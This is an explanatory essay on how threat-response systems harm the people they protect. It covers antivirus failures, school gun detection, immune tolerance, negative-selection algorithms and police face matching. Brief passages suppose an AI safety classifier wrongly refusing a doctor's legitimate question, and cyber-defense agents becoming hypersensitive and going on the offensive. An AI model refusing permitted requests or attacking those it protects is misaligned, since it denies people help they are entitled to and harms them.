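# Preventing defensive AI systems from misclassifying the people they are meant to protect

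## What it means for a defense to attack the people it protects

A threat-response system detects possible threats and, with little delay, acts on them or prompts people to act. Examples include antivirus software, bank fraud filters, the gun detectors that some schools run, air-defense systems, and the safety classifiers that block requests to AI models when they flag them as dangerous. Each is meant to keep a protected population (people or, by extension, machines or cells) from harm, but sometimes treats a member of that population as a threat. The immune system makes the same mistake. Immunologists have studied how the body usually avoids it for more than a century, and computer scientists have borrowed from their work since the 1990s.

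### An antivirus update that disabled Windows

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee sent its customers a routine update, a file of virus descriptions numbered 5958. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, the update was meant to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks system executables and memory. On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software instead misidentified svchost.exe, a healthy Windows file, as the virus and quarantined or deleted it. Windows relies on svchost.exe to run background services, including networking, so the machines lost their connections and restarted repeatedly.

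Malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, a SANS Institute incident handler told Krebs on Security (2010). BetaNews' *One very false positive* adds that a scanner hunting for a rogue Windows service will probably have to refer to svchost.exe anyway, because that process launches the service. The virus and the file it hid behind therefore looked alike to the scanner. A McAfee engineer later told customers that the new virus description was too broad to catch the virus without also catching the legitimate file, according to 404 Tech Support (2010), a blog whose author heard the talk. A test in the standard environment would have exposed the problem, but another engineer had changed the company's test environment to match a government defense customer's, and nobody had changed it back.

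The damage reached people who had never heard of the update. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported that a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms, and that state police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. At one multinational company, 50,000 PCs failed. McAfee estimated that the update affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts but declined to say how many machines that included. IEEE Spectrum reported guesses as high as 300,000.

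McAfee's faulty update was meant to catch a virus that, according to ITBusiness.ca, was a low-level threat. Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central tool, which seems to have spread the bad one faster, as Bruneau (2010) reported that day in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. The tool could not reverse the update because the broken machines had no network connection. In most cases a technician had to go to each PC, and each repair took an estimated 30 minutes. For the company with 50,000 disabled machines, that comes to about 25,000 hours of work.

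McAfee promised extra tests for any update that touches critical system files. It also planned to keep an expansive "white list" of such files on its own servers to further protect against false positives, according to iTnews' *McAfee apologises for security update blunder*.

Only one part of the threat-response system went wrong in this case, which makes it useful for naming the parts. A *sensor* gathers data. Here it was the scanner that read files as the computer used them. A *classifier* judges the data, which here was the job of the scanning engine and its file of virus descriptions. The *threshold* is the score above which the system treats a case as a threat. Many classifiers produce a numerical score, and the operator chooses the cutoff. The threshold is less visible with virus descriptions. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 IBM paper, Kephart described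 the typical "signature" as a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes, which a scanner may match exactly or only roughly. The threshold is then effectively how closely a file must match the signature. The *responder* acts on the threat, for example by quarantining a file, freezing an account or sending a police officer.

McAfee's classifier mistook a vital operating system file for a virus. The sensor had read the right file, and the responder did what it should do to a virus. The error caused damage only because the responder could remove the file without human approval. If the system had only logged the detection, the emergency rooms in Rhode Island would have stayed open.

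### Counting the errors

A classifier produces a *false positive* when it classifies a harmless person, request or object as a threat, and a *miss* when it classifies a real threat as harmless. The expected number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of examined cases that are real threats. The invented numbers below describe a system that examines 10,000 cases.

| | Classified as a threat | Classified as harmless | Total |
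|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 8 (caught) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 9,890 (rightly left alone) | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The base rate here is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The system catches eight threats in ten and flags about 1 percent of harmless cases. Because harmless cases are so much more common, 100 of its 108 alarms, or 93 percent, flag someone harmless. People use "false positive rate" for both the 1 percent and the 93 percent, so it helps to check what a quoted rate divides by. McAfee's half of one percent was a different measure, the share of all customers who were affected, and the owner of an XP machine could learn almost nothing from it about the risk to that machine.

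Lowering the detection threshold catches more threats but also flags more of the innocent, and raising it does the reverse. People in the antivirus industry knew this in 2010. A commenter on the Krebs on Security report, who described himself as an antivirus vendor, wrote that customers want aggressive detection and that false positives of this kind are the downside.

### Three kinds of harm

The harm a false positive does depends on the response. In the clearest case, the system, or someone it has alerted, *acts against* a member of the protected population. In October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty Doritos bag in his pocket when the school system's AI gun detector, made by Omnilert, raised an alarm. Police officers arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, Allen told The Baltimore Banner.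 They found the bag. School safety staff had reviewed the alert and canceled it within two minutes, according to the district's timeline in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, but the principal reported it to the police anyway.

Other defenses harm people by refusing them help. A spam filter that deletes a genuine email is a mild example. *Mother Nature's 7 Lessons for a Safer World* (Nautilus, 2023), by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and six co-authors, mentions it alongside friendly fire in war. A bank that declines an honest customer's card does the same kind of harm. So would a safety classifier that turned away an emergency doctor's question about treating nerve-agent poisoning because it resembled a poisoner's question. Refusals are probably easier to overlook than arrests, because the person whose message vanished may never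 learn of it.

A defense can also harm the people it protects *by malfunctioning*, without misjudging anyone. The clearest example superficially resembles the McAfee case. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and a great many of them crashed. The company called it a "widespread outage" in its notice, *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

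The mechanism was different, though. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template, released in February 2024, for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. For months this did no damage, because every rule CrowdStrike wrote for the template had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a wildcard matches anything. The company's tests used wildcards there too. Then, on July 19, it sent out two new rules, one of which required a real comparison with the 21st value. The software tried to read that value, accessed memory past the end of the 20-item list, and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

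The crash came before the comparison could return a result, so the software did not mistake a harmless program for a threat. Accurate rules with the same defect would have caused the same crash. CrowdStrike therefore fixed its software engineering. It added a check on the length of the list, tested every field with something other than a wildcard, and began releasing new rules in stages, to a few machines before the rest. Better discrimination between harmless programs and threats would have protected McAfee's customers but not CrowdStrike's. Staged release is the one remedy that would have helped in both cases, and CrowdStrike lists spikes in false positives among the failures it should contain.

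### The immune system's version of the problem

*Autoimmunity* is an immune attack on the body's own tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, the immune system attacks the pancreas, which produces insulin, so patients must inject insulin to keep their blood sugar within a safe range (US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, *How Can the Immune System Go Awry?*, 2024). The immune system normally shows *tolerance*, which means it has learned, or is forced, not to attack the body's own tissue.

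The most important cells here are *T cells*. A T cell carries a receptor that recognizes particular *peptides*, short fragments of protein that other cells display on their surfaces. A healthy cell displays fragments of the body's own proteins. A cell infected with a virus also displays some fragments of viral protein, and a T cell whose receptor binds one of these firmly enough can kill the infected cell or direct other immune cells to respond. In terms of a threat-response system, the displayed peptides are the data, the receptor is the classifier, the binding strength is a score with a threshold, and the killing is the response.

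Telling the body's peptides from a microbe's is hard because both are made of the same building blocks, and the number of possible invaders makes it harder. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) cites an estimate that the immune system must be able to detect as many as 10 quadrillion patterns, while the body was then thought to have only about 100,000 genes with which to build everything. The immune system makes up for this shortage by assembling receptors partly at random. This produces enormous variety, but it also makes some receptors very likely to fit the body's own peptides.

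The body removes many of the T cells that carry such receptors before they mature, a process known as negative selection. But significant numbers of self-reactive cells still circulate in healthy people, according to the 2025 review *Autoimmune Diseases*, and other immune cells keep them in check. So a person without autoimmune disease may still have many cells capable of causing it. This may encourage designers of machine defenses, because it shows that the body can stay safe with an imperfect classifier when further controls prevent mistaken recognition from leading to an attack.

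Allergy is related to autoimmunity, but it is a reaction to something foreign and harmless, such as pollen. The two are easy to tell apart in the body but harder to separate in human institutions, where a visitor to a school or a new customer at a bank is unfamiliar to the system but still among the people it should protect.

### From "horror autotoxicus" to a "digital immune system"

The question of why the body does not attack itself goes back to the German physician Paul Ehrlich, who injected goats with red blood cells around 1900. According to the review *Cognitive and Memory Functions in Plant Immunity*, goats that received cells from another species or another goat made antibodies that destroyed those cells, but no goat made antibodies against its own cells. Ehrlich named this principle *horror autotoxicus*, roughly a dread of poisoning oneself. For the next half century, many took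 this to mean that autoimmunity never happens. But Ehrlich had written that a "possible failure of the internal regulation" might explain many diseases, a passage that *The Autoimmune Model of Schizophrenia* quotes to counter the later reading.

In the late 1950s the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed a mechanism for immune tolerance. In his theory, each immune cell recognizes one target, and the body deletes or silences the cells that recognize itself. The remaining cells attack whatever is foreign. The theory explained a lot, but it did not easily account for some ordinary facts, which Duhamel and Salzet (2025) review in *Self or nonself*. A mother's body tolerates a fetus that is genetically half foreign, and people live with vast numbers of microbes and depend on some of them. In the 1990s the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed the danger model, in which the immune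 system responds to signs of damage, such as molecules that spill from stressed or dying cells, rather than to foreignness alone. The body may therefore ignore a protein in healthy tissue and attack the same protein in an injury. Immunologists have not accepted every part of the model, and Duhamel and Salzet still count the removal of self-reactive cells among the core processes. The model's distinction between reacting to what is foreign and reacting to damage applies easily to machines. A system can flag a program because the program is unfamiliar, or because it has started to overwrite other people's files.

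Computer scientists took up the older, self-and-nonself picture first. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* considers a 1994 paper by Forrest and colleagues on detecting altered files to be the first attempt to apply specific models of the immune system to a computer. But the same year, Kephart warned that this approach could cause an "auto-immune response", in which a defense would mistake legitimate software for a virus. Kephart argued that the body can safely reject nearly everything unfamiliar because it seldom loses anything by doing so; blood transfusions and organ transplants came too late to affect evolution. Computer users, however, install new programs all the time. The body can also replace a cell that it kills by mistake, whereas a user without backups cannot replace a lost program. Kephart concluded that a false positive "may be much more harmful than the virus itself",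 which fairly describes what happened to McAfee's customers sixteen years later. The proposed IBM system therefore treated unfamiliarity only as a reason to check whether the new software behaved like a virus.

Forrest and colleagues likewise preferred misses to false positives, because another layer of defense might catch what one layer missed. That reasoning is sound where another layer exists. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) describes a system that would derive and deploy a remedy for an unknown virus within minutes. A pilot in IBM's antivirus product was due that year.

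Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, revived the phrase for a broader proposal, calling on the United States to build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and move to contain them. Banks already do this with card fraud. Nouri would extend it to power grids, disinformation and laboratories that make DNA to order, where a model could halt production on finding a toxin gene. The main attraction is speed. Nouri praises such systems for "responding before humans even know something is wrong", but this also leaves less time for anyone to notice that the system has the wrong target. Nouri asks for rigorous testing and protection against tampering but does not discuss false positives, which could affect people developing vaccines, since some of them order DNA that resembles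 a pathogen's.

In a short essay written after the CrowdStrike outage, a contributor to an online forum warned that cyber-defense agents might become hypersensitive and go on the offensive, which would amount to an autoimmune disease in AI. The contributor gave no data and cited the outage as a small preview, but no detector had become too sensitive in that case, so McAfee's update would have been a better example.

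## How the immune system trains its cells to spare the body

T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. Each developing cell builds its receptor by joining gene segments at random and adding extra genetic letters at the joins. This process can produce more than a quadrillion different receptors (Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues, 2020, *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*). The cells then go through two rounds of selection before leaving the thymus.

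### Two rounds of selection

Proteins called MHC molecules hold the peptides on a cell's surface, and a T cell recognizes the peptide and the MHC molecule together. In the outer part of the thymus, developing T cells die if their receptors cannot recognize the body's own MHC molecules, a process called positive selection. The survivors move to the inner part, the medulla, for negative selection. There they meet cells that display the body's own peptides, and a T cell that binds one of these too strongly usually dies. A T cell that receives a signal of intermediate strength may instead become a regulatory T cell, which restrains other immune cells, as Passos, Faça and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aire and Fezf2 Shape the Medullary Thymic Epithelial Cell Immunopeptidome*.

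The original evidence for deletion came from mice engineered to carry T cells that react to a peptide found only in males. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) describes how researchers compared the survival of these cells in the two sexes and found that males, whose own bodies contain the peptide, deleted them.

### How the thymus displays distant organs

Rare medullary epithelial cells in the thymus switch on up to 90 percent of all protein-coding genes, including genes that otherwise work mainly in the liver, thyroid or retina. Immunologists used to assume that tolerance to pancreatic proteins such as insulin had to come from outside the thymus, because T cells still in the thymus have never been to the pancreas. Then several groups found the insulin gene active in these epithelial cells, first in rodents and later in people. *Deconstructing the Thymic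 Microenvironment Through Genesis to Senescence* (D'Andrea, Zhao and Gray, 2025) reports that the amount of this activity is linked to a person's risk of type 1 diabetes.

Much of this activity depends on the AIRE gene. The AIRE protein helps the cell's gene-reading machinery restart where it has stalled, in stretches of DNA that most other cells keep closed. It differs from most proteins that switch genes on, which bind to a particular DNA sequence. People who inherit a defective AIRE gene from both parents develop autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS1), in which the immune system attacks several organs, often including the parathyroid and adrenal glands.

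Experiments on mice show that the fault lies in the thymus. Mice without the gene developed autoimmunity in several organs. When researchers transplanted the supporting tissue of their thymuses into mice that had no thymus, the recipients also became autoimmune. The disease was no milder when mice without the gene were raised in germ-free conditions, so the T cells that escape deletion apparently need no infection to provoke them.

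A second gene, FEZF2, controls a set of organ-specific proteins largely separate from AIRE's, and mice without it become autoimmune even when their Aire gene is intact. The thymus also contains "mimetic" cells that resemble cell types from elsewhere in the body, such as muscle or gut cells. But Passos and colleagues point out that any one medullary cell makes only a small share of these proteins at any given moment. A T cell therefore has to visit many of them to encounter a fair sample of the body's proteins.

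### Too little time to meet every peptide

A T cell probably doesn't spend enough time in the thymus to be tested against every peptide the body can display. Mora and Walczak put the stay at four or five days, long enough for contact with about 500 display cells. They cite an estimate, based on how often mature T cells in mice recognize a given peptide, that each T cell screens about 7,000 peptides, or 2 to 10 percent of the total.

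Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, arrive at a higher number. They count only the two days during which contact with a body peptide can kill a T cell. At five encounters an hour, the T cell would meet 240 display cells in that time. It would meet between 20,000 and 200,000 of the roughly 426,000 peptides in their analysis, depending on how many different peptides each display cell carries. Even at the top of that range, it leaves the thymus having met fewer than half of them.

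To explain how the immune system comes to tolerate the rest of the body, Meyer and colleagues treat this as a machine learning problem, where a program also has to handle cases that were not in its training data. They argue that this kind of generalization requires two conditions, and that the immune system meets both.

The first condition is that the training examples resemble the cases that come later. For T cells, this means peptides common in the body should also be common in the thymus. The group estimated how abundant each peptide is in the thymus and across 29 other human tissues, and found a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only 0.6 percent of the body's peptides were missing from the thymus.

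The second condition is that similar cases get similar reactions. T cells meet this condition through *cross-reactivity*, which means that one receptor can react to many similar targets. The model represents each receptor by the peptide it fits best and has it react to all sufficiently similar peptides too, typically about 1,000 of the 64 million possible sequences of six amino acids. A T cell dangerous to the body therefore has many chances to be deleted, because meeting any one of the body peptides it reacts to is enough. The body's peptides also cluster, so a receptor that best fits one of them reacts on average to 44 others, compared with 12 if the same number of peptides were scattered at random.

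### The arithmetic of survival

Let *T* be the combined share of the thymus's peptides that a given T cell reacts to. One random sample misses all of them with probability 1 − *T*. If the cell draws *k* independent samples, the probability that it misses every time, and so survives, is

(1 − *T*)^*k*

Suppose that *k* is 20,000. A T cell that reacts to one peptide in 10,000 (*T* = 0.0001) survives with a probability of about 14 percent. If its targets are ten times rarer (*T* = 0.00001), the probability rises to about 82 percent. Bringing the second cell down to 14 percent would take 200,000 samples, or ten times as much training. (The number of samples is larger than the number of different peptides met, because common peptides turn up again and again. In the model, 100,000 samples yield only 58,000 different peptides.)

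Negative selection therefore gives the weakest protection to peptides that are rare in the thymus. If a T cell's targets are also rare in the rest of the body, it has little to attack, so the model scores each T cell by the abundance of its targets outside the thymus. Rare peptides are also partly protected by their similarity to common ones. A peptide's abundance was almost unrelated to that of similar peptides (a correlation of 0.09), so a T cell that best fits a rare peptide may well die when it meets a similar but common one. The worst case is a peptide that is scarce in the thymus but plentiful in some organ, and some known targets of autoimmunity are peptides of this kind.

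Scoring harm by abundance makes sense for tissue, but it would be a poor way to judge a defense that protects people. A fraud filter that works well for 99 percent of a bank's customers but constantly blocks the other 1 percent would get an excellent score. The formula is more useful to designers as a warning that relying on a random sample will protect unusual people least.

### What the model predicts

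Meyer and colleagues calculated how much harm the surviving T cells could do, compared with the T cells in a body without negative selection. Self-reactivity was more than 80 percent lower when each T cell met 5 percent of the body's peptides, and more than 95 percent lower when each met 23 percent.

They then removed these factors one at a time. Making all peptides equally common in the thymus reduced the protection by 5 to 20 percent. Scattering the body's peptides at random, so that they no longer clustered, reduced it by 15 to 30 percent. Most of the generalization comes from each receptor's ability to bind many peptides. Without this cross-reactivity, almost no protection was left, because a T cell would then die only if it happened to meet the one peptide it fits best.

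In the model, when each T cell met 60,000 peptides, deleting only 58 percent of self-reactive receptors was enough to cut self-reactivity by 92 percent. The surviving receptors mostly had few or rare targets in the body. Other studies, some of them theoretical, put the share deleted at 37 to 75 percent, so the model's figure is at least plausible.

To model APS1, the group removed 3,361 genes from the simulated thymus. These were the human counterparts of genes that depend on Aire in mice, and removing them eliminated about 15 percent of the peptides. The group then looked for receptors whose chance of survival had risen by 50 percent. These receptors could react to 19 of the 21 proteins that an earlier study of patients' blood had identified as targets of the immune system in APS1.

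The score of 19 out of 21 supports the model only weakly. Random sets of 21 human proteins did as well about 3 percent of the time. That figure implies that the model marked roughly 70 percent of all proteins as possible targets, so a random set would typically score about 15. Eleven of the 21 are interferons, closely related signaling proteins that the model is likely to mark or miss together. And the blood study looked for antibodies, whereas the model describes killer T cells. The evidence from whole tissues may be better. The peptides targeted by the most likely survivors were 1.6 times as abundant in organs that APS1 affects as in those it spares, while body peptides as a whole showed no such difference.

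### Which parts are measured

Nobody watched T cells pass through a human thymus and counted the survivors. The model combines measurements with several layers of inference.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Gene activity in the thymus and 29 other tissues | Measured in human samples |
| Abundance of each peptide | Inferred from gene activity |
| Which peptides the MHC molecules carry | Predicted by software |
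| Which peptides a receptor reacts to | Predicted by software trained on laboratory tests of 10 receptors |
| Number of peptides a T cell meets | Simulated, using cell-line data and imaging of mouse T cells |
| Deletion, and the protection that results | Calculated from the formula |

Two of these steps look weak. Gene activity is a rough guide to what a cell displays. Passos and colleagues report that it typically explains 30 to 60 percent of the variation in protein levels, and a protein must still be cut up and loaded onto an MHC molecule before a T cell can detect it. The predictions of cross-reactivity are also only modestly accurate. The software scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and the model relies on cross-reactivity more than on anything else. The figures of 80 and 95 percent therefore show that sparse sampling could work, but not how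 well it works in a person.

### Random examples or well-chosen ones

Six years earlier, Wortel and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about random sampling. They began with a problem outside immunology, telling English from other languages using six-letter strings. Their program generated every possible six-letter detector and deleted those that matched any of 500 strings from *Moby Dick*, about a page of text. The remaining detectors reacted more often to Xhosa, a South African language, than to new English strings, so the program had generalized beyond the 500 strings.

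This worked only when cross-reactivity was moderate. If a detector had to match all six letters, deleting it gave no information about other strings. If a single matching letter was enough, detectors reacted to both languages, and training often deleted all of them. Requiring three adjacent letters to match worked well. The program also did worse as the languages became more alike.

Human and microbial peptides were more alike than modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides had many close neighbors among human peptides, and none had a close neighbor among the other HIV peptides. After training on random human peptides, the simulated T cells reacted to HIV peptides only slightly more than to human peptides left out of the training set, even when that set was large.

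A random sample of training peptides includes many similar ones, which all delete the same T cells, and misses isolated peptides, whose T cells then survive. Wortel and colleagues computed sets of peptides that deleted as many different self-reactive T cells as possible. T cells trained on these sets distinguished human from HIV peptides much better than those trained on random samples. The sets were rich in rare amino acids, and simply favoring peptides that contain them also improved discrimination, both for HIV and for all seven other pathogens in the study.

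This need not contradict the finding of Meyer and colleagues that random sampling is enough, because the two groups measured different things. The 2026 model measures how much self-reactivity remains, which corresponds to false positives. An immune system that deleted nearly every T cell would do very well on that measure but couldn't fight a virus. The 2020 model also takes account of misses, because it measures whether the surviving T cells react more to foreign peptides than to unfamiliar human ones.

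Meyer and colleagues checked that random peptides could still bind about as many receptors after selection as before. A real virus would be a harder test, because its peptides resemble the body's more closely than random sequences do. The researchers leave open how to balance sparing the body with detecting microbes. Random examples may therefore be enough to prevent most attacks on the body, but doing so without letting microbes through may require good examples.

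No one knows whether the thymus selects its examples in this way. Wortel and colleagues suggest that its display machinery might favor certain peptides. They say the ideal experiment would give two groups of animals thymic peptides with different amounts of redundancy and compare their T cells. Available techniques did not allow this, and they call the lack of a direct test a major limitation.

### How little the body's peptides differ from a microbe's

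The similarity that caused trouble in the HIV simulation is general. In *How Different are Self and Nonself?*, Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues (2026) conclude that the body's peptides and those of microbes follow nearly identical statistical distributions. In an earlier version, *How different are self and nonself?*, Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022) put the difference between human and viral peptides at about 0.2 bits, so examining one viral peptide raises the odds that it is viral by an average factor of only about 1.15.

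No general rule about what foreign peptides look like can then work well. Mayer and colleagues considered a case in which the body's peptides outnumber foreign ones ten to one. If a detector used the best available statistical rule and was set so strictly that it caught only one foreign peptide in a thousand, about half of its alarms would still be false.

The immune system can learn to spare the body because the body's peptides form a fixed list. There are roughly 500 billion possible sequences of nine amino acids, and human proteins contain only about 10 million of them. T cells can respond to sequences that are absent from the list, even if those sequences look entirely typical of it. In most machine learning, memorizing examples instead of learning what they have in common is a mistake called overfitting, but here it is the only approach that works.

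However, more than one viral peptide in a thousand is identical to a human one, and more than one in a hundred differs from a human one by a single amino acid. Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues conclude that T cells should be most sensitive to peptides one or two substitutions away from the body's own, because foreign peptides are densest at that distance. This fits the ability of T cells to attack cancers, whose mutated proteins often differ from healthy ones by one amino acid. It also fits a database of laboratory tests in which foreign peptides one or two substitutions from a human peptide provoked T cells more often than distant ones did, although the database includes only peptides that someone chose to test.

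A T-cell receptor that reacts to a viral peptide may also react to a similar human peptide, in which case the thymus is likely to delete it. *Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes* (Calis, de Boer and Keşmir, 2012) reports that only 0.2 percent of the foreign peptides that cells display are identical to a displayed human one, but estimates that T cells should be unable to distinguish about a third of them from the body's own. Because each receptor recognizes many peptides, a short training period can protect most of the body, but the same breadth causes T cells to miss some foreign peptides. So a high rate of tolerance does not by itself show that a threat-response system has been well trained.

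### The self-reactive cells that remain

Mora and Walczak doubt that deletion is the main safeguard, partly because so many self-reactive T cells circulate in healthy people. If the thymus reliably deleted such cells, the cells that died there should have different receptors from the survivors. But neural networks trained on receptor sequences could not distinguish cells dying in the thymus from mature cells in the spleen.

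Mora and Walczak acknowledge several possible explanations for this failure. Some of the dying cells may have been dying for other reasons, including rough handling in the laboratory. The study also examined the two halves of each receptor separately, although a T cell uses both to recognize its target. And the deletions may be too many and too small for current software to find.

They argue more broadly that no simple rule for recognizing the body would last, because microbes would evolve to satisfy it. Without such a rule, T cells would have to meet the body's peptides one by one, and there is not enough time. The model of Meyer and colleagues partly resolves this problem, because its T cells need no rule that covers the whole body, only a chance to meet one of the several peptides they react to. But the model still leaves between 30 and 65 percent of self-reactive receptors undeleted,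 so it does not support the older view that the thymus removes them all. Mora and Walczak describe negative selection as important but not sufficient, and point to later controls such as regulatory T cells and quorum sensing, in which a response requires enough T cells to react together.

Vantomme and Klatzmann (2026), in *Thymic selection of the T cell receptor repertoire is biased toward autoimmunity*, report that thymic selection leaves women's killer T cells enriched in receptors for body proteins associated with autoimmune disease. This may help explain why women are more susceptible to such diseases than men.

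## Training a machine on examples of the people it protects

A T cell is tested against only a sample of the body's peptides before it leaves the thymus, but a computer can compare every new detector with every stored example of normal behavior. A detector that passes this test will never react to a stored example. It may still react to harmless behavior missing from the examples, so who suffers the false positives depends largely on which examples are chosen.

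### Negative selection as an algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned negative selection into a way of noticing changes to computer files. The algorithm works like this:

1. Generate random strings to serve as candidate detectors.
2. Compare each candidate with every stored example of normal data, and discard any that match.
3. Deploy the rest. If a deployed detector ever matches something, the data have changed.

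In the paper's example, the stored examples are eight four-bit strings. The algorithm compares four random candidates, 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001, with these strings. It discards 1000 and 1001 because they match stored examples, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus later changes the protected string 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it and raises an alarm.

Longer strings almost never match exactly, so the algorithm counts two strings as matching if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. With a small *r*, each detector matches many strings, much as a cross-reactive T cell recognizes many antigens.

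The number of random candidates the algorithm needs is

−ln(*Pf*) / (*Pm* (1 − *Pm*)^*Ns*)

Here *Pm* is the probability that two random strings match, *Ns* is the number of stored examples, and *Pf* is the probability that the set of detectors fails to detect a random change. To keep the failure probability down to *Pf*, the algorithm needs about −ln(*Pf*)/*Pm* working detectors. A random candidate becomes a working detector only if it matches none of the examples, which happens with probability (1 − *Pm*)^*Ns*, the same form as the survival formula for T cells. Dividing the number of working detectors by this probability gives the number of candidates needed.

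If *Pm* is 0.01 and a failure rate of 10 percent is acceptable (*Pf* = 0.1), the algorithm needs about 230 working detectors, however many examples it stores. With 500 examples, about one candidate in 150 survives, so the algorithm must generate about 35,000 candidates. With 1,000 examples, one in 23,000 survives, and it must generate about 5.3 million.

Doubling the examples therefore multiplied the work by about 150. This is a problem because adding examples of harmless behavior is the obvious way to prevent false positives. Forrest and colleagues suggested making the detectors narrower as the examples increase, with *Pm* close to 1/*Ns*. That greatly reduces the number of candidates needed, but the same coverage takes ten times as many detectors.

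| Stored examples | *Pm* | Candidates needed | Detectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 35,000 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5.3 million | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6,300 | 2,300 |

The formula's predictions were fairly accurate in experiments. It predicted that generating 46 detectors to guard 128 random 32-bit strings would take about 33,600 candidates, and the program needed 34,900 on average. The detectors caught 84 percent of changes to a single string, somewhat below the predicted 91 percent. TIMID, a real virus, was easier to catch because it changed more of the file. It alters the first five bytes of a program and adds 300 more at the end, and ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials.

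These experiments measured missed detections but could not measure false positives, because the algorithm treats any change as an intrusion. One of the test "infections" was an ordinary edit, in which the researchers added a short loop to a program and recompiled it. Just two detectors flagged the new version 74 percent of the time. A user who installed a legitimate update would have seen the same alarm, and the paper states that the method suits data that stay fairly stable.

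The formula also gives a rough idea of the danger to people the examples leave out. *Pf* is the chance of missing a random string, malicious or not. Detectors that catch 90 percent of random intrusions would therefore also flag about 90 percent of harmless strings that were equally unlike the examples. The rate is lower for most new harmless data, which resemble the examples, because the algorithm has already discarded the detectors closest to the examples. But it stays high for a person whose behavior is unlike anyone else's.

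### Detectors that keep learning

Network traffic changes every day, so an intrusion detection system has to keep up with it. In the late 1990s Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest built one that used 49 bits to describe each connection by the two computers involved and the type of service. The system spread its detectors across the machines on a local network. Each new detector had a trial period, and the system deleted it if it matched any connection during that time.

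A detector that passed the trial raised an alarm only after several matches within a limited period, so one odd connection did not trigger one. If the human operator did not confirm the alarm, the system deleted the detector. Most detectors also had a limited lifespan, and their replacements trained on more recent traffic.

In Hofmeyr's tests, the system caught real intrusions and raised few false alarms. But this result depends on how well the traffic in the trial period represents the rest of the year. A payroll program that runs once a month could not run during the trial and then look like an intruder. The training data must also be clean, because if an intruder is already active during the trial, the system will delete the detectors that would have caught the intrusion.

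### Does the method work well enough?

In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues published several critiques of negative selection. One objection was that the formula implies exponential growth in computation, which they thought made the string-based version impractical for real networks. Other researchers had tried to avoid this growth by replacing strings with lists of numbers. Stibor's group tested that version on a standard collection of network connections, and it detected fewer attacks than ordinary statistical methods did.

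They also found that negative selection needed examples of attacks as well as normal behavior to classify accurately. A rival method, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around normal examples and needed only those. This was a serious criticism, because the main attraction of negative selection was that it could learn from harmless examples alone, and nobody has examples of attacks that haven't happened yet.

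Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor answered the objection about computing time in work published from 2009 to 2011. They showed that a program can build a compact lookup structure directly from the examples, without generating any detectors, and that this structure classifies strings exactly as the complete set of detectors would. Doubling the number of examples only doubles the training time, and checking a new string takes time proportional to its length.

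This approach also makes it easier to see what negative selection learns. The simplest kind of detector is a three-letter fragment at a fixed position. If a system with such detectors trains on "marble" and "garden," a new word passes only if each of its three-letter fragments appears at the same position in one of those examples. "Garble" passes, because "gar" comes from "garden" and the remaining fragments come from "marble." "Gamble" fails, because no example begins with "gam," even though it is also an English word. Adding "gambit" and "ramble" to the examples would fix this.

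So a negative selection program is basically a record of fragments from its training examples, which it can recombine. It spares some harmless cases that were not among those examples, but only if they consist entirely of recorded fragments. Elberfeld and Textor found a way to build this record with little computation, but the resulting classifications are the same as before, so accuracy has not improved and the second of Stibor's objections still stands. There is little reason today to choose negative selection over a good statistical method. Either will still misclassify harmless people who are unlike its examples.

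### Face recognition and the people it confuses

British police use face-matching software that makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and these errors are unusually well documented. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. The software scores how similar the faces are and returns the closest candidates, which officers then review. A false positive here is an innocent person whose custody photograph comes up as a possible match.

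The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, carried out the test with 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with some teenage police cadets (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. To measure false positives, NPL removed each volunteer's own picture from the collection before searching for that person, so any candidate that scored above the threshold had to be wrong.

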